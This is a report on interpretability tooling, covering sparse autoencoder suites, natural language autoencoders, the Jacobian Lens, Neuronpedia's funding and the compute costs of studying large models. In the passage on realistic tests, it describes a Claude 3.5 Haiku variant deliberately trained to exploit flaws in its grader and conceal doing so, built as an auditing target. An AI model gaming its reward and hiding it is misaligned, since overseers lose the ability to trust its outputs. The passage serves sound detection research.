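Another group at Alibaba, working with the Beijing Institute of Technology, has tried to fill that gap. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports training SAEs for chat versions of Qwen3 on 14 Nvidia H20 chips. The SAEs cover every layer of the models with 1.7 and 4 billion weights but only the first nine layers of the 8-billion-weight model. In June 2026 the group promised to publish the dictionaries in the coming months.

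| Suite | Builder | Models | Types per layer | Total weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Google DeepMind | Gemma 2, 2 and 9 billion | 3 | Hundreds of billions |
| Llama Scope (2024) | Fudan University | Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | About 172 billion |
| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Google DeepMind | Gemma 3, 270 million to 27 billion | 4 | Over 1 trillion |
| Qwen-Scope (2026) | Alibaba | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | 1 | About 253 billion |

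Individuals usually save money by covering fewer layers. Adam Karvonen trained SAEs for four sizes of Qwen3, with up to 32 billion weights, and Neuronpedia hosts one middle layer of each. Bartosz Cywiński did the same for the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3. The largest of Karvonen's Qwen3 models has 64 layers, so covering only one cuts the number of dictionaries by a factor of 64. A middle layer is often enough to look for a concept, but a researcher can't use it to follow a calculation from layer to layer.

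Training on less text also lowers the cost. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* covers all 64 layers of a recent Alibaba model, but each SAE was trained on only 110 million tokens of programming data, about a seventieth of what most Gemma Scope dictionaries used. The developer wanted the SAEs to help train a small model that speeds up the large one. The SAEs would probably be a poor guide to how the model handles ordinary conversation.

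Outsiders also build dictionaries for models whose makers haven't supplied any. Chanin has released SAEs for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3. On 14 October 2026, Neuronpedia listed his dictionaries for Gemma 4 but none from Google, and it listed none from Ai2 for Olmo 3. A researcher can therefore sometimes get dictionaries for a new model before its maker releases any, though she may have to wait for a volunteer to build them.

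### Turning activations into words

SAE features are unlabeled, so someone has to look at the passages that activate each one most strongly and guess what they have in common, or pay for a language model to do so. Anthropic has released two newer tools that produce words directly.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses two language models in place of the two matrices of an SAE. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and tries to recover the activation. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for text that leads to a small error. The team scores a pair by the share of variation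 it recovers:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $\hat{h}$ the reconstruction and $\bar{h}$ the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0.

This reward doesn't require the text to be readable, and in some early runs the text became gibberish even as the score rose. To prevent this, the team first trains both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, then penalises the verbalizer for drifting too far during the later training.

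NLAs helped Anthropic find a fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA explanations mentioned Russian well before the answer began, as if the model were treating the user as a native Russian speaker. The team then searched the training data and found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language.

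But the explanations often include false details. Given a text about Korean historical records, an NLA might name a source that the text doesn't mention. The team found that general themes were more reliable than specific claims, and that claims that appeared at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The team recommends using NLAs to form hypotheses and other methods to test them.

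Kit Fraser-Taliente invented the method as an Anthropic Fellow. Anthropic released the training code in May 2026. kitft's *NLA Models* collection on Hugging Face has pairs for four open models: Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, and Llama 3.3 70B. Each pair works on one layer. Anyone can try the pairs for the two largest models on Neuronpedia, with a default limit of 120 requests an hour.

For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, or 576 chip-hours, and raised the score from 0.38 to 0.71. Using an NLA also takes a lot of compute, because it writes about 500 tokens for every activation. Volunteers can train small ones. Neuronpedia reports that Andy Xu trained a pair for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, and that it worked surprisingly well for simple concepts but couldn't reproduce more complex results.

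The Jacobian Lens is much cheaper. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use it to find words that a model is inclined to say, either now or later in its answer. They start from an older technique, the logit lens, which takes a residual stream from the middle of the model and converts it to word scores as though it had come from the last layer. This often gives nonsense in early layers, where the model may represent things differently. The Jacobian Lens corrects for the difference with one matrix per layer:

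$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{l,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

The fraction measures how a small change to the stream at layer $l$ and token $t$ affects the final layer at the same token or a later one. Averaging over 1,000 prompts leaves the effects that hold in general. A researcher multiplies an activation by $J_l$, applies the model's usual conversion to word scores and reads the top words. For example, when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, a Qwen model answers correctly without writing out any steps. Inside the model, the lens ranks "spiders" first, although the word is in neither the question nor the answer.

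For Llama 3.1 8B, each matrix would have 4,096 × 4,096 weights, or about 17 million, a sixteenth as many as the smaller Llama Scope dictionary. The difference in data is bigger, since 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens contain 128,000 tokens, compared with the billions used to train a dictionary. According to Anthropic's notes on the code, about 100 prompts give usable results. *jspace-lenses* describes fitting a lens for a 1.3-billion-weight DeepSeek model overnight on an Apple laptop, with 40 prompts.

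Anthropic released the code and worked with Neuronpedia on a public demonstration, but Anthropic doesn't maintain the code or accept contributions. Neuronpedia has used the code to prepare lenses for 36 models, up to Llama 70B, and is asking volunteers for more.

The basic lens can only identify concepts that fit in a single token, and its output for roughly the first third of the layers is mostly noise. It also may not suit every model. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* tested how often the lens recovered the model's top prediction for the next word on 60 prompts. The lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. The author checked the code carefully, but the test is rather harsh because the lens is meant to find words the model might output at any later point, not just the next one.

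### Counting the releases on Neuronpedia

Neuronpedia's front page listed 35 releases on 14 October 2026, each with a credit. The table counts each release once, whatever its size, and classifies its builder by that credit. The second column leaves out nine entries that are not mainly SAEs or transcoders, such as the Jacobian Lens, the NLAs and a viewer for attention heads.

| Builder | All releases | Dictionary releases |
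|---|---|---|
| Named people, with no organisation given | 14 | 14 |
| Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba | 8 | 4 |
| University groups | 5 | 2 |
| Anthropic Fellows | 3 | 1 |
| EleutherAI and Apollo Research | 2 | 2 |
| Goodfire | 1 | 1 |
| Anonymous, under peer review | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 35 | 26 |

The site credits one set of transcoders to Hanna and Piotrowski without naming an organisation, but elsewhere calls the two authors Anthropic Fellows, so this report counts the set as a fellows' release.

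Of the 26 dictionary releases, 18 name a model in the title, and 15 of those are for company models: four each for models from OpenAI, Alibaba and Meta, and three for Google's. One of Meta's four is a version of Llama that DeepSeek trained further. The other three are for models from nonprofits, two for Ai2's Olmo 3 and one for EleutherAI's Pythia. All four releases from the large companies are for their own models. Outsiders released another ten for company models, not counting Goodfire's.

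The count is good evidence that people outside the big companies can make dictionaries and that they mostly make them for company models. It doesn't show who does most of the work, because Gemma Scope 2 and a single SAE for Olmo 3 each count as one release. Measured in weights, Gemma Scope 2 is several times as large as Llama Scope, and Google and Alibaba would account for most of the total.

The credits don't show who employed or paid people, so the 14 releases by named people aren't necessarily independent work. Chanin made five of them and works for Decode Research, which runs the site. Bloom, who co-founded Decode Research, made two. The site's staff may hear about some projects sooner than others, and the list leaves out dictionaries that are only on Hugging Face, such as the programming suite for Qwen3.8. The number of releases also doesn't show how much people use them.

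### Are SAEs worth the cost?

Many researchers now doubt that SAEs are the best tool for practical tasks. AxBench, a benchmark from Stanford's language-processing group, tested methods for detecting a concept in a model and steering the model towards it. Its subtitle, as Neuronpedia lists it, gives the result: "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders". One baseline was to ask for the concept in the prompt.

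The Google DeepMind team that built Gemma Scope also had disappointing results. In its tests, ordinary linear probes, which need labelled activations but no dictionary, were better than SAE features at detecting harmful requests. The team has since made basic SAE research a lower priority, though it still released Gemma Scope 2 because it hoped others would find it useful.

An SAE's apparent quality depends a lot on the measure. OpenAI's 16-million-feature SAE for GPT-4 scores 98.2% on a common test, which compares the damage from replacing an activation with the SAE's copy to the damage from replacing it with zeros. Zeros damage the model's predictions so badly that even a poor copy scores well. Gao and colleagues therefore preferred to express the damage in terms of training compute. This gave the much less favorable result mentioned earlier, that GPT-4 with the SAE inserted performs like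 a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

Labels can mislead in a similar way. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that responds to the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". An earlier test scores the label "stop" highly because the word appears whenever the feature is active, even though it also appears in many cases when the feature isn't. Lieberum and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on a reliable way to measure an SAE's quality.

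The NLA study included a more realistic test. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit supposed flaws in the system that grades its answers, such as by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI agent had to discover the underlying cause of this behavior. An NLA reliably helped the agent, even when it couldn't search the training data, but an SAE didn't. The SAE had features for particular habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

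This result comes from the team that developed NLAs, and it covers only one target model. The comparison was also somewhat uneven, because the team built the NLA from a copy of the target model, which already contained the hidden knowledge, while the SAE learned only from general text. In earlier work at Anthropic, similar agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the target. A dictionary evidently captures ideas poorly when they are rare in its training text. This is a serious problem for public dictionaries, since most builders train them on ordinary web text, while safety researchers often look for unusual behaviour.

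Alibaba's Qwen team has responded to such doubts by using SAEs to improve its models. In one example, a Qwen3 model mixed Chinese into an English answer. The team ranked the features by strength, found one for Chinese text and suppressed it, and the mixing stopped. The team also used SAE features during training to discourage unwanted language switching and endless repetition. The steering examples show that features can affect behaviour, but they are single cases and lack the comparison with a simpler method that was AxBench's main point.

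He, Wang and colleagues used SAE features to make Qwen3 chat models refuse requests. They used an example request about hacking to find suitable features, and counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry". A model could use such a phrase and still help, so this is fairly weak evidence that the features control refusal itself.

A better defence is that SAEs can do jobs that prompts and probes can't. A researcher must know what she is looking for to train a probe, whereas a dictionary may turn up something unexpected, as when Goodfire found the strange fan fiction in Olmo 3's training data. Transcoders also let researchers trace how one feature leads to another, and McDougall and colleagues cite a surge of such studies as a reason for building Gemma Scope 2. Even Anthropic's NLA team used an attribution graph built from sparse features to check one NLA result,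 which suggested that Claude had worked out a sum before calling a calculator and then ignored the calculator's wrong answer.

The big company suites are less essential than their cost suggests. If nobody trains dictionaries for a new model, a researcher with its weights and some labelled examples can still build a probe for deception or harmful requests, and she can fit a Jacobian Lens with little compute. Tracing a calculation through every layer would be much harder, because that requires a full set of dictionaries, and companies have built three of the four largest suites.

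## Who paid for the tools and their upkeep

Most interpretability tools continue to cost money after their release. Writing one usually means supporting one or two people for several months. A hosted service also needs servers, which cost more as the number of users and the size of the models grow. A library's developers don't have to pay for servers, because users run it on their own computers. Both kinds of tool need maintenance for as long as people use them, because companies keep releasing new models.

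### Research grants that produced tools

Funders often pay for a tool without setting out to. In July 2023, Joseph Bloom received $25,000 to study small models trained to choose moves in a simulated grid. The money came through Manifund, a charity that gives selected people budgets to hand out. Partway through, he asked his two main funders whether he could switch to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and they agreed. In his Manifund progress report, *Independent Researcher*, he describes using a few open-source libraries to build his own software for training SAEs. That software became SAELens.

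Most of the grant paid for Bloom's time, and computing was a small part of the cost. He estimated that one SAE for GPT-2 Small took 12 hours of computing at $3 an hour, so 12 of them cost about $400. He expected larger models and repeated runs to cost more, and thought his budget of $10,000 a year for computing might be two to five times too low.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a charitable fund that supports work on catastrophic risks, paid for some of the early research on SAEs in the same way. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues report that it had given Logan Smith $40,000 every six months for two years. Smith worked on the 2023 SAE paper by Cunningham and colleagues. In October 2023 the fund awarded Smith, Hoagy Cunningham and Aidan Ewart a total of $83,852 to continue their work. Linchuan Zhang, the report's main author, considered the SAE work by both this group and Anthropic among the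 most meaningful advances in AI safety that year. But a senior researcher who read a draft strongly disagreed about the independent work, arguing that only Anthropic's study had given other researchers enough evidence to build on. Zhang found this plausible but not overwhelmingly convincing, and admitted to lacking the expertise to judge.

The largest grants went to established groups. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, recommended $2,642,273 over four years for Nora Belrose at EleutherAI to study interpretability and hire others. In *Northeastern University Large Language Model Interpretability Research 2024* (2024), the foundation recommended $1,095,017 over two years for David Bau, whose group built nnsight. It also recommended $70,000 for Neel Nanda's independent research. All three grants were for research, so it isn't clear how much of the money paid for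 software. The US National Science Foundation separately funds the NDIF service.

### How Neuronpedia began

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference site for the neurons in GPT-2 Small. Two existing projects helped him start. OpenAI had published data and code from an experiment that used GPT-4 to guess what individual neurons respond to. Nanda's website, Neuroscope, showed the passages that activated each neuron most strongly.

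GPT-4's explanations of what neurons respond to were not very good, so Lin built a game in which people tried to write better ones. A language model used each explanation to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to each word in a passage, and the software scored the explanation by comparing these predictions with the real activations. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) reports that players submitted over 10,000 explanations and that half scored higher than GPT-4's. However, the scoring used only passages that strongly activated the neuron, so an explanation that was too broad could still do well.

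Lin hoped to use the explanations to train models that could explain neurons accurately. But he came to think the game served only one part of one research question. In early 2024, with Bloom's guidance, he closed the game and began building tools for researchers. One of the first jobs was to put Bloom's GPT-2 Small dictionaries, which contained about 295,000 features, online.

Money was short throughout this period. Austin Chen of Manifund gave $2,500 for work Lin had already done, which he estimated would have cost $10,000 to $20,000 at market rates. Another funder approved $25,000. By 9 February 2024, Lin had spent all his grants and was paying for the site himself while working more than 70 hours a week.

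Lin then asked for $250,000 to run the site for a year. His appeal, Manifund's *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, breaks the budget down:

| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Taxes | $90,000 |
| Lin's living costs | $60,000 to $84,000 |
| Contractors and other help | $36,000 |
| Servers and databases | $36,000 to $60,000 |

About four-fifths of this would have gone on people and taxes. The servers were cheap because Neuronpedia hosted only GPT-2 Small, which can just about run without a GPU. Lin warned that even GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion weights, would need GPUs and cost much more. The site now hosts models more than 20 times that size.

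The LTFF agreed to fund Neuronpedia soon afterwards. Later in 2024, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended that the investor Jaan Tallinn give $133,000 to Decode Research, which runs the site (*SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2024). In the S-Process, each of 12 advisers estimates how useful each further dollar would be to an applicant, and software turns the estimates into grants. Of the $133,000, $86,000 came from the main group of advisers and $47,000 from a simulated adviser that averaged all 12. The money was for general support, so Decode could spend it on servers or salaries.

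In March 2025 Lin released Neuronpedia's code and over 4 terabytes of data, which covered 11 models and included more than 50 million explanations. The team had put most major changes to the site on hold for two months to prepare. The main reason for the release was that the team didn't have enough engineers to build all the new features each research project needed. Researchers can now add the features they need and offer them back to the public site, or run private copies with their own dictionaries. The release also protects users if Decode runs out of money, because somebody else could put the site back online if they could pay for the servers.

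### What the site does for a study

An SAE published in a code repository is a large file of numbers. To label even one of its features, a reader has to load the model and run it over a lot of text. Neuronpedia does this in advance for every feature and shows each feature's results on a page called a dashboard. The dashboard lists the passages that activate the feature most strongly, the output words it promotes, how often it is active, and usually a suggested explanation.

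This makes it much easier to check a paper's claims. If a paper claims that a feature detects sarcasm, a reader can follow a link to the feature's dashboard, type in a few sincere sentences and see whether it responds to those too. She can also strengthen the feature and see how the model's answers change. None of this requires a GPU or code. If she starts with a topic instead, she can search more than 50 million features by their explanations, or enter some text and see which features it activates.

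This work takes a lot of computing. Decode Research planned 40 million dashboards for the first Gemma Scope, and each needed an explanation written by a language model. Even at a tenth of a cent each, the explanations alone would cost $40,000. Chanin and colleagues list more than 64 million features in Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind released in December 2025. Decode Research was still uploading dashboards for those features in late January 2026.

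Google DeepMind had paid to train the dictionaries, but Decode asked charitable donors to help fund displaying them. Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team and is a Manifund regrantor, suggested that Decode apply. According to Manifund, he expected to cover at least part of the cost from his budget. It is a little odd for donors to pay to make a Google release easier to use, but without the dashboards the release would have been useful mostly to people with their own GPUs.

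### Small grants for maintenance

TransformerLens has no servers to pay for, so its main cost is the maintainer's time. The LTFF gave Bryce Meyer $50,000 in August 2023 to build and improve open-source interpretability tools, some months before he took over the library. In 2025 he asked for $10,000 for two months' work on version 3, plus $3,000 for Fabian, a contributor he was mentoring. He estimated that $30,000 would pay for him to manage the library for the rest of the year.

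Manifund's *Neel Nanda* page shows that Nanda paid the first $13,000. He disclosed in his comments on the proposal that several of his own projects would benefit, though he wouldn't gain financially. Meyer later reported that he had funding for full-time development until the end of the year.

Meyer's $10,000 works out to $5,000 a month, compared with about $9,100 for Anthropic's first fellows. The jobs are different, but hundreds of projects depended on Meyer's library. He also volunteered to answer users' questions, work that the grant proposal didn't list as a cost.

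SAELens got similar help. Curt Tigges, who had most of Decode's research experience, had left, and Nanda worried that the organisation needed someone like him to work alongside Lin. In Manifund's *Support for SAELens and other Decode Research Projects*, Nanda explains that he asked David Chanin to apply and granted the full $6,800 requested.

These grants seem to have been good value, but two major libraries relied on the same person noticing that they needed money. Callum McDougall, whose course uses TransformerLens, called keeping such libraries running "a neglected and difficult task". One likely reason for the neglect is that a research grant may lead to a paper, while successful maintenance just keeps the software working, so funders have little to show for it.

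Growing interest in the field doesn't necessarily bring more funding for tool maintenance. Around 2024 the LTFF raised its standard for mechanistic interpretability grants because other funders and employers had become more interested. This makes sense for research, but a company that hires more interpretability researchers may add users to a free library without paying anyone to maintain it.

### What the public figures add up to

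The table lists the main grants to the builders of these tools for which an amount is public.

| Funder | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | EleutherAI | $2,642,273 | Research led by Nora Belrose |
| Open Philanthropy | Northeastern University | $1,095,017 | Research led by David Bau |
| Jaan Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | Decode Research | $133,000 | General support |
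| Open Philanthropy | Neel Nanda | $70,000 | Independent research |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Bryce Meyer | $50,000 | Open-source tools |
| Manifund | Joseph Bloom | $25,000 | Independent research |
| Manifund (Nanda) | TransformerLens | $13,000 | Version 3 |
| Manifund (Nanda) | Decode Research | $6,800 | SAELens and other projects |
| Manifund (Chen) | Neuronpedia | $2,500 | Work already done |

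The total is about $4 million. Only $205,300 of it, or 5%, was specifically for a tool or the organisation behind one. The true share is probably higher, because several grants to Neuronpedia are missing. *Compositionality and Ambiguity*, a proposal by Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom from around late 2024, puts the funding for Decode and Neuronpedia projects linked to Bloom at more than $500,000. Grants to those projects whose amounts are public add up to less than a third of that.

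Neuronpedia now lists Decode Research, Open Philanthropy, the LTFF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), Anthropic, Manifund "and others" as supporters, but doesn't say how much each gave. There appears to be no public figure for Open Philanthropy's or AISTOF's support, and the LTFF hasn't published an amount for Neuronpedia.

The funding is also less varied than it looks from the list of supporters. Open Philanthropy gave the LTFF two dollars for every dollar from other donors, up to a limit, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $90,000 for Manifund in the same round as its grant to Decode. If one or two of the largest donors lost interest in interpretability, several of these funders might have less to give at the same time.

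### Investors and company payrolls

Investors put $50 million into Goodfire in April 2025, less than a year after it was founded. That is about 12 times the total in the table. Menlo Ventures led the round, and Anthropic was among the other investors. In *Announcing our $50M Series A*, Goodfire says it will use the money to expand its research and develop its commercial platform, Ember, with customers.

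Goodfire has made some of its work free for outsiders to use. It released its Llama SAEs three months before the funding round, and it has published its methods for tracing a model's behaviour to training examples. But it kept its version of the circuit-tracing code private. Goodfire has also formed a partnership to apply interpretability to materials science, and its research in 2026 includes ways to reduce false statements by language models. These are sensible projects for a company that needs customers, but they show that investors' funding for interpretability research doesn't necessarily lead to tools for safety researchers.

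AI companies also pay for tools through salaries and fellowships, which mostly cover the first of the three costs. For example, Anthropic paid for the first versions of circuit-tracer and the Jacobian Lens, but Neuronpedia runs both for the public. When a company releases a popular tool, it can therefore create running costs for a nonprofit. A donation from Anthropic to Neuronpedia might cover only part of the cost of hosting Anthropic's own research.

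### Does company money steer the tools?

Anthropic has invested in Goodfire, supports Neuronpedia and pays fellows to write tools. The argument for accepting such money is that it helps keep public tools running. Lin's experience in early 2024 shows what can happen without steady funding. Company projects can also help other researchers, who can use the new functions added to Neuronpedia.

Neuronpedia may come to favour its supporters' methods, even if nobody asks it to. Its team is small, so building an Anthropic demonstration leaves less time for other groups' methods. Newcomers may then learn the methods with the best demonstrations and assume these are the most important.

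Neuronpedia's front page marks nine of its 35 releases as "featured", which allows a rough test. The table compares each company's share with what is known about its support.

| Source of release | Has it funded Neuronpedia? | Releases | Featured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and its fellows | Yes | 6 | 5 |
| Google DeepMind | Not listed | 2 | 2 |
| OpenAI | Yes, an early grant | 2 | 0 |
| Alibaba | Not listed | 1 | 0 |
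| Everyone else | – | 24 | 2 |

The front page favours company research, especially Anthropic's. Large companies and their fellows account for seven of the nine featured releases but only four of the other 26. One of the two outside releases, from Fudan University, extends Anthropic's circuit tracing, so the company's methods are even more prominent than the table suggests. The other is SAE Bench, from Adam Karvonen and Can Rager.

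Money doesn't explain the pattern very well, though. Neuronpedia features both of Google DeepMind's releases, although the company isn't named as a supporter. It features neither of OpenAI's releases, although OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants funded Neuronpedia early on, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever*. The numbers are small, and a past grant may have less influence than a current one. But a simpler explanation is that Neuronpedia features large or interactive projects that many visitors will want to try, and companies can afford to make more of those.

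The timing of Anthropic's support doesn't answer the question either. Lin didn't name Anthropic among the important contributors he thanked in March 2025, and Neuronpedia announced its first collaboration with the company that June. Anthropic may have begun giving money because the two were already working together. Before that collaboration, Neuronpedia ran as a research platform for well over a year, mainly on charitable grants. We don't know how much Anthropic gives, so we can't tell whether the site now depends on that money.

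Access to a company's unreleased work may influence a small nonprofit more than donations do. When Decode asked for money to make the Gemma Scope dashboards, Lin at first gave few details because he was "semi-concerned" that Google DeepMind might not want them revealed. Chen asked for more openness, and Lin agreed that secrecy was unnecessary because the project was already public. The incident was minor, but Lin was being cautious on behalf of a company that isn't named as a funder.

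Neuronpedia also appears to feature work that doesn't suit its partners. It added a way to search "concepts" for AxBench, the Stanford benchmark on which simple methods beat SAEs, even though SAEs were the site's main subject. Its October 2026 post included a project with the MIT Media Lab. In November it presented *ICA Lens*, which looks for interpretable directions without training another dictionary. The method relies on a statistical difference: meaningful directions tend to respond strongly to a few kinds of text and weakly to everything else, while random directions usually give values closer to a bell curve. *ICA Lens* suggests trying this method before paying for a large SAE.

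Company research gets a much larger share of the attention on Neuronpedia than its share of the releases, but there is little sign that donations are the cause. Charitable money may become harder to distinguish from company money. Manifund expects a lot of money from Anthropic and OpenAI to flow into AI safety soon. It says many of its best regrantors have been AI lab employees, and in 2026 it planned to ask such people to provide part of the money they hand out.

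## Computing power: how much is needed and where outsiders get it

To run a model at a useful speed, a researcher normally needs enough GPU memory to hold all its weights. She can estimate this by multiplying the number of weights by the bytes per weight. Smaller models usually use two or four bytes per weight. Developers often compress the largest models to one byte per weight or less, which loses some precision.

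### Memory, time and price

| Model | Weights × bytes each | Memory | Hardware that can hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 124 million × 4 | 0.5 GB | A laptop or a free online notebook |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion × 2 | 16 GB | One GPU with 24 GB |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70.6 billion × 2 | 141 GB | Two H100s (160 GB) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion × 2 | 810 GB | Eight H200s (1,128 GB) |
| A trillion-weight model, compressed | 1 trillion × 1 | 1,000 GB | Eight H200s, barely |
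| The same model, uncompressed | 1 trillion × 2 | 2,000 GB | Sixteen H200s |

These figures cover only the weights. The activations need some room too, so two H100s are a tight fit for the 70-billion-weight model.

Short experiments on a model of that size are cheap. Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, gives the median price of an H100 in November as $3.92 an hour, so renting two for four hours costs about $31. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say experiments become much harder above 70 billion weights. Beyond that size, a researcher often needs several machines and has to fit her experiment around the software that divides the model between them.

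Dictionaries need less memory than this but more time. The usual training method stores three other numbers with each weight, for a total of 16 bytes. One of the smaller Llama Scope dictionaries, with 268 million weights, therefore needs about 4.3 GB. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that training one SAE on a language model took about 24 hours on a single A100, an older Nvidia GPU. At that rate, training one SAE for each of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers would take 768 GPU-hours and cost about $1,500 at Sarı's median A100 price of $1.94 per hour. Many university groups could afford that. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope cost far more because it has dictionaries of several types and sizes, most trained on billions of tokens.

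Some research on SAE methods needs very little computing power. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used 210,000 activations from the smallest Pythia model, which took about 40 seconds to collect on one A100, roughly two cents' worth of computing. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026) measured how much SAEs damage the predictions of nine models, the largest with 9 billion weights.

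### Goodfire's run on a trillion-weight model

Kimi K2 Thinking is an open-weight model with about a trillion weights, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Goodfire wanted to train an SAE on one of its layers and first had to collect activations for 3 billion tokens, roughly half the length of English Wikipedia. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* reports that one machine with eight GPUs handled 14,000 tokens a second. On one machine, the job would take

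$$\frac{3 \times 10^{9}}{14{,}000} \approx 214{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 59.5 \text{ hours}$$

so ten machines need about six hours, as Goodfire says. The compressed data filled about 33 terabytes, or 11,000 bytes per token. Kimi K2's residual stream has 7,168 numbers, which take up 14,336 bytes at two bytes each, so compression saved about a quarter. Only one of Goodfire's figures is slightly off. It says that a simple setup running at 100 tokens a second would need over a year, but the answer is 347 days.

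The run used 80 GPUs for just under six hours, or 476 GPU-hours. Goodfire doesn't name the type of GPU. At the median November price for an H200, $4.61 an hour, the cost would be

$$476 \times \$4.61 \approx \$2{,}200$$

Sarı found H200s listed at $2.09 to $13.78 an hour, so the estimate ranges from about $1,000 to $6,600. It excludes storage, failed attempts, training the SAE itself and the engineers' time.

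Goodfire says a simpler approach on the same hardware would have taken closer to a week. A full week would cost about $62,000, so better software cut the cost by a factor of up to 28.

Goodfire got this speed by modifying SGLang, an inference server similar to vLLM. Its engineers had the model read text prepared in advance rather than generate new text. A model can process many tokens of existing text at once, but must generate new text one token at a time.

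As with vLLM-Lens, the main difficulty was keeping track of which activation belonged to which word. SGLang mixes tokens from unrelated documents, as vLLM does, but it also cuts long documents into chunks and processes them separately. The activations for one document can therefore arrive in several pieces, mixed with those of other documents. If each chunk holds 4,000 tokens, for example, the tenth token of the third chunk is token 8,010 of the document. Goodfire's software recorded each piece's document and position so it could reassemble the documents. An error here might not crash the program, but it would attach activations to the wrong words and make the SAE's features misleading.

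The model was also spread over eight GPUs, each of which computed only part of every layer. Goodfire read the residual stream just after the GPUs had combined their results, so it didn't have to assemble the pieces itself. vLLM-Lens does much the same.

Each machine produced about 200 megabytes of activations a second before compression. The GPUs made a quick copy of each batch in their own memory and carried on, because stopping to save each batch to disk would have left them waiting much of the time. One background process moved the copy to the computer's main memory, and another sorted it, compressed it and wrote it to disk.

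Goodfire then trained the SAE and used its features to steer Kimi's reasoning as the model wrote it. Its examples of the features and the steering show that the method can work, but not how accurate the SAE is. Goodfire used the 3 billion tokens for what it calls an initial pass. Most Gemma Scope dictionaries were trained on 8 billion, even though they were for models less than a hundredth of Kimi's size.

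Finding 80 GPUs can be harder than paying for them. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. When SemiAnalysis asked suppliers for 64 H100s or H200s, half were completely sold out. In early November 2026, Sarı could confirm that H100s were available in only 30% of listings.

### How NDIF shares one model among many users

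A researcher who patches one sentence uses a large model for about a second but must first load all its weights. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) avoids most of this waste by keeping models loaded and letting many people use the same copy. The service is free for research and teaching, but NDIF's *The Fabric* says users need a US affiliation or a US collaborator.

Suppose a researcher wants to repeat the John and Mary experiment on Llama 3.1 405B. NDIF's *Get Started* tells her to install nnsight and register for a free key. On her laptop, nnsight loads only an outline of the model, with the names and shapes of its parts but not the 810 gigabytes of weights. She writes the patch as she would for GPT-2 and adds `remote=True`. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe what happens next:

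1. nnsight turns her code into a description of the operations and sends it to NDIF as text.
2. NDIF passes the description to the group of GPUs that already hold the model. Each GPU has a slice of the weights and receives the whole description.
3. The GPUs run the model together and make the replacement when they reach the chosen layer.
4. NDIF collects the results, and her laptop downloads only the values she asked to save, such as the logits for John and Mary.

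A researcher's patch affects only her own run, not the shared weights. The model's outline comes from Hugging Face, so if the model's maker requires people to apply for access there, she needs that permission before using the model on NDIF.

In June 2025, NDIF (2025) announced a version of nnsight that, unlike the original design, accepts any code inside an experiment. This makes the library more flexible, but a shared service then needs other ways to stop one user's code from interfering with another's.

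Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tested NDIF on Facebook's OPT models, which have from 125 million to 66 billion weights. They repeated the patching test from their comparison of libraries, once on a machine where they had to load the model first and once through NDIF. Loading time on their own machine grew almost in proportion to the model's size. NDIF already had the model loaded, but sending the experiment over the network added a roughly constant delay. NDIF was faster for models with 3 billion weights or more. A researcher who keeps her own copy loaded all day would benefit less, because she loads it only once.

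The team also compared NDIF with Petals, a service in which volunteers' computers each hold a few layers of a large model. The two were about equally fast at ordinary predictions, but NDIF was much faster at patching because it edited the activations on the server, while Petals had to send them to the user's computer for editing and back. The team ran this test on private copies of both services with one GPU, so it compares the designs, not the public services.

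### NDIF's models, users and funding

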